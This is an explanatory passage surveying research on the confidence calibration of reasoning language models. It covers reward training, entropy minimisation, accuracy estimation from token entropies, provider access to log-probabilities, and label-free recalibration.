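Training with rewards for correct answers has since become the standard way to produce reasoning models, but it harms calibration. Suppose that, on one type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A model that gives A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4 earns a reward on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the questions, while a model that always gives A earns one on 60%. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, though A is still right only 60% of the time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) confirms that reward training can put most of the probability on a single output.

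*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave its own responses higher probabilities after training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) measures the resulting miscalibration in nine open reasoning models and compares several confidence scores on mathematics and general questions. The table gives averages over 36 combinations of model and dataset.

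| Score | ECE | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of token probabilities, whole response | 19.7% | 0.655 |
| Same, final answer only | 29.6% | 0.622 |
| Confidence stated in words | 26.8% | 0.635 |
| Agreement with 100 further samples | 9.0% | 0.836 |

The probabilities of the final answer were the worst calibrated, likely because the model has already written out its conclusion by then and the last tokens mostly copy it. The calibration errors of the token-based and stated confidence also grew as accuracy fell. Confidence that stays high on every task looks well calibrated on easy questions but is too high on hard ones, where a user most needs a warning.

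Several groups have tried to train models to be better calibrated. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that training for accuracy and training for calibration pull the model's parameters in conflicting directions, so they train for the two separately. Their method matched GRPO's accuracy and was better calibrated. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state a confidence with each answer and rewards it for being both correct and calibrated. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also trains a separate confidence estimate, on the grounds that token probabilities reflect how likely the text is rather than how likely it is to be correct.

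A reward that depends on both entropy and correctness does not necessarily produce calibration. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) adds α·exp(−H) to the reward for a correct answer and subtracts β·exp(−H) for a wrong one, where H is a measure of the response's entropy. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected addition is

(αp − β(1 − p)) · exp(−H)

The expected reward is largest at zero entropy whenever p is above β/(α + β). With α = β, this means complete certainty earns the highest expected reward even for an answer that is right only 60% of the time, although the incentive is a fifth as strong as for an answer that is always right. Such a reward can help separate probably right answers from probably wrong ones, but the resulting probabilities are unlikely to match accuracy.

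### Training on confidence alone

Some methods train the model without correct answers, rewarding it for low entropy instead. This is the language-model counterpart of entropy minimisation in classifiers. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports higher scores on five mathematics and science benchmarks across several model families. Accuracy and confidence rose together during training, and accuracy was most closely related to the entropy of the last few tokens in a response. Some of the largest gains came from models that had scored near zero because they did not follow the instructions, so not all of the improvement was in reasoning.

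In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), a model trained to minimise entropy collapsed into repeating the same character whatever the question. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it has very low entropy. Longer training runs also made the model write longer responses, and extra predictable tokens lower the average entropy. Another confidence score, self-certainty, improved performance without this collapse.

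According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), entropy minimisation helps only if the original model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability and its confidence is related to correctness on the questions at hand. Even then, the training may eventually make the model overconfident and worsen its reasoning. Low entropy is then weaker evidence that the answers are right, as with an adapted classifier.

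### Estimating accuracy on new tasks

Token probabilities may still help to estimate a model's accuracy on a whole batch of questions, even if they are miscalibrated, as long as labelled data show how they relate to accuracy. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, tested this with nine open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters and ten science and mathematics benchmarks, from primary-school word problems to olympiad questions. Their method works as follows:

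1. Record the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step of a response, and compute the token entropy from these.
2. Summarise the response in up to 17 numbers. Ten describe the distribution of its token entropies: the mean, standard deviation, maximum, five percentiles, skewness and kurtosis. The others are the sum of the entropies and six scores based on the probabilities of the chosen tokens.
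3. Train a small classifier on labelled benchmarks to predict from these numbers whether a response is correct.
4. Average the predicted probabilities over a new benchmark to estimate the accuracy there.

In the main test, the classifier was trained on an easy benchmark (GSM8K) and a hard one (OlympiadBench), using only ten numbers describing token entropy, and then used to estimate accuracy on the other eight benchmarks. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) of the estimates and the correlation between estimated and true accuracy. The last column comes from a separate test on chats.

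| Model | Error (points) | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with chat ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 7 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 8 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 9 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Ministral-3 8B | 8 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Ministral-3 3B | 7 | 0.98 | −0.22 |

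The correlations are high partly because the benchmarks differ so much in difficulty. The models averaged 26% on OlympiadBench and 11% on LiveMathBench, and the word problems are far easier. An error of 8 points is small compared with these differences, but it would hide a drop in accuracy from 80% to 75% on one task.

The choice of labelled benchmarks affected the error most. With one training benchmark, the median error was 20 to 27 points, depending on the model, and with four it was 6 to 16. The best pair, GSM8K and OlympiadBench, had a median error of 8.7 points, about the same as the best set of four. The worst pair, two hard benchmarks, had an error of 25.9 points, probably because the classifier saw too few correct answers. The type of classifier and the number of features changed the median error by only a few points.

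Average thresholded confidence (ATC) is simpler than Entropy Sentinel and did as well or better. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro applied it to each of the 17 numbers separately. The table gives median errors in points for the two best ATC versions and the main configuration of Entropy Sentinel.

| Method | All training sets | GSM8K and OlympiadBench | MATH and SciBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC, highest token entropy | 8 | 9 | 8 |
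| ATC, sequence log-probability | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| Entropy Sentinel | 13 | 9 | 14 |

This comparison uses the best of 17 versions, chosen after the fact. The worst, which used the geometric mean of the token probabilities, had an error of 20 points. The length-normalised log-probability ranks responses in exactly the same order, so ATC should give the same estimate with either score, but its error with the log-probability was 17 points. The gap must come from a mistake or a difference in how the scores were processed. Entropy Sentinel's main configuration also leaves out the sums over a response, which were among the best features for finding individual errors. That may explain some of its deficit.

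The method's ability to estimate accuracy on a benchmark was almost unrelated to its ability to find individual errors. Differences in AUROC explained less than 10% of the variation in estimation error, and some estimates were close even where the AUROC was near 0.5. The constant model described earlier, which gives every input the same confidence, is an extreme case.

No single feature was reliably the best at finding individual errors. With GPT-OSS, the length-normalised log-probability had an AUROC of 0.413 on MATH and 0.333 on GSM8K, both worse than guessing, but 0.764 on OlympiadBench. Dividing by length can't fully explain the two low scores, because average token entropy is also divided by length and reached 0.774 on MATH and 0.745 on GSM8K.

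The total log-probability reached 0.907 on MATH. Its magnitude grows with response length, and long responses may have been wrong more often simply because the experiment cut them off at 2,048 tokens, some perhaps before the final answer.

### Ratings of open-ended chats

Chats have no correct answers, so Memoli Buffa and Del Corro measured quality with ratings from a language model, GPT-5.4-mini. They sorted 1,300 turns of real conversations into 11 categories, trained on ten and predicted the average rating of the eleventh. This worked for four of the nine models, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.91. For the other five, the confidence interval for the correlation included zero. Ministral-3 3B had a correlation of 0.98 on the benchmarks but −0.22 on the chats, so success on questions with checkable answers does not always carry over to chats.

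For the four successful models, the features may have identified the type of task instead of the quality of the responses. The published correlations between average token entropy and rating are positive for these models, from 0.78 to 0.94, so categories with higher entropy got better ratings. On the science benchmarks, high entropy went with errors. Creative writing allows many continuations and may suit a small model better than mathematics, so high entropy could go with good ratings there. If the features identified the type of task, they might miss a decline in quality within one category. Response length does not explain the result, since adding it to the features changed little.

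Memoli Buffa and Del Corro recommend checking the method on the actual model and its traffic before relying on it. They also recommend retraining it whenever the temperature, the prompt or the output format changes, because these alter the entropies without changing what the model can do.

### Which providers expose token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can access all its logits. Providers of commercial models decide what to return, and their choice changes between versions.

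- **Google.** Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform in July 2025. Newer models no longer return them. When a user asked about this on a Google forum (J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*), a reply, apparently from Google staff, confirmed that the change for the Gemini 3 series was intentional. The user still got them from Gemini 2.5 Flash.
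- **OpenAI.** The reference page OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that newer reasoning models may not support every setting. In user tests in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of each chosen token when reasoning was off, but requests for alternative tokens often failed. Another user found, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, that GPT-5.1 returned no log-probabilities when the output had to follow a fixed data format.
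- **Anthropic.** Developers can call Claude through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* explains that it silently ignores most settings it does not support, and the Chinese version of the page, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists log-probabilities among the ignored settings.

This access determines what one can compute. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) sorts detection methods by the outputs and the number of runs they need. The table sorts the scores in this section the same way.

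| Available output | Scores one can compute |
|---|---|
| Top 20 token probabilities | Token entropy (approximately), all Entropy Sentinel features |
| Probability of the chosen token only | Sequence log-probability, with or without length normalisation |
| Text only | Discrete semantic entropy, agreement between samples, stated confidence |

Entropy computed from twenty candidate tokens per position is nearly as good as entropy computed from the full vocabulary. For Phi-3.5-mini, using the full vocabulary typically changed the AUROC of Entropy Sentinel's features by about 0.002. One candidate is not enough, because the entropy sum then has only one term, −p log p. That term is 0.046 for a token with a probability of 0.01 and 0.049 for one with a probability of 0.95, so a very unlikely token looks about as certain as a very likely one. Pawar and colleagues got only one candidate per position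 from GPT-5.4, so their token score for that model did not contain a true entropy.

Scores that need only text require more computation, since ten samples take about ten times as much as one answer. Anthropic's compatible interface returns one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests. Claude 4.7 and later models also reject temperatures below 1 in that interface. Semantic entropy uses samples drawn at temperature 1, so they are still available, but the separate low-temperature answer that Farquhar and colleagues scored for correctness is not.

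### Calibration with few or no labels

The close relation between agreement and accuracy in reasoning models suggests using agreement in place of labels. Sampling 100 answers to every question is too expensive in use, so Zollo and colleagues learn the relation in advance, from pairs of answers:

1. For each unlabelled question, generate two answers. Record a confidence score for the first answer, such as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and whether the second answer agrees with it.
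2. Fit a curve that never decreases and gives the rate of agreement at each score.
3. In use, generate one answer, compute its score and read the confidence off the curve.

One pair of answers provides little information about a single question, but the agreement rate across many pairs is informative. If the second answer matches the first on 70 of 100 questions with scores near 0.95, the method replaces 0.95 with 0.70.

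With 400 unlabelled questions per dataset, this cut the average ECE of the token probabilities from 19.7% to 6.9%. A version that used correct labels reached 5.1%. The AUROC hardly changed (0.647 against 0.655) because the curve keeps the scores in the same order, apart from ties. Zollo and colleagues therefore trained a new score on the model's internal features to predict agreement. Trained on two answers per question, this score had an AUROC of 0.685 and an ECE of 8.3%. A similar version that used another model's features worked about as well, so the approach also suits commercial models that return only text.

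The method's guarantee covers agreement between answers, not their correctness. If a model gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 80% of the time, two answers agree with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 68%, but the accuracy is only 20%.

The guarantee also requires the questions in use to resemble the calibration questions. Zollo and colleagues tested cases without this resemblance, and the table gives the average ECE in percent.

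| Change between calibration and use | Token probabilities | Recalibrated token probabilities | Learned score | Agreement with 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different languages | 13.5 | 8.1 | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| Different mathematics dataset | 10.1 | 14.0 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Different general questions | 29.0 | 18.0 | 15.7 | 14.1 |

Recalibration helped in most cases, but it made the token probabilities worse when the mathematics dataset changed. A user can avoid part of this problem by recalibrating on current questions, which requires a second answer to each question but no labels. This would restore the relation between score and agreement, but on the general questions, even 100 new samples per question left an ECE of 14.1% because the models often agreed on wrong answers.

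Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, use labels from old data instead. They train a second predictor of correctness on labelled source questions, apply it to unlabelled target questions, and fit a nondecreasing curve that maps the original confidence to the second predictor's output. The second predictor can use information that is impractical or unavailable in daily use, such as the model's internal features, because daily use requires only the fitted curve.

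The second predictor can be wrong about individual answers without distorting the curve, as long as its errors cancel among answers with the same original confidence. But if it is 8 points too optimistic throughout, the curve is also 8 points too high. Unlabelled data cannot reveal this bias, and adding more does not reduce it.

With 500 labelled source questions and 500 unlabelled target questions, the method reduced the mean squared error of the confidence scores by 4.9% to 16.4% compared with a curve fitted on source labels. This test covered two small models, each under a shift in difficulty, a shift in task and a shift in subject. Adjusting the curve to harder mathematics problems clearly helped for Llama, although it made results worse on one subject. For Qwen, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

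A curve of this kind cannot recover information that the original score lacks. Dey and colleagues describe a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 80% of the time. All its errors are on questions where it confuses minutes with hours. Lowering the confidence to 0.8 makes the model perfectly calibrated but reduces the mean squared error only from 0.17 to 0.16. A predictor that recognised those questions could reduce the error to zero. In their experiments, using the second predictor directly also gave a lower error than the curve for both models under all three shifts.

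Better confidence values can also lead to worse decisions. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as having a human check one, the best policy is to accept answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 and check the rest. For Qwen on the mathematics problems, adapting the curve lowered the highest confidence from 0.900015 to 0.899516, just below this threshold, so the share of answers accepted without a check fell from 73% to zero.
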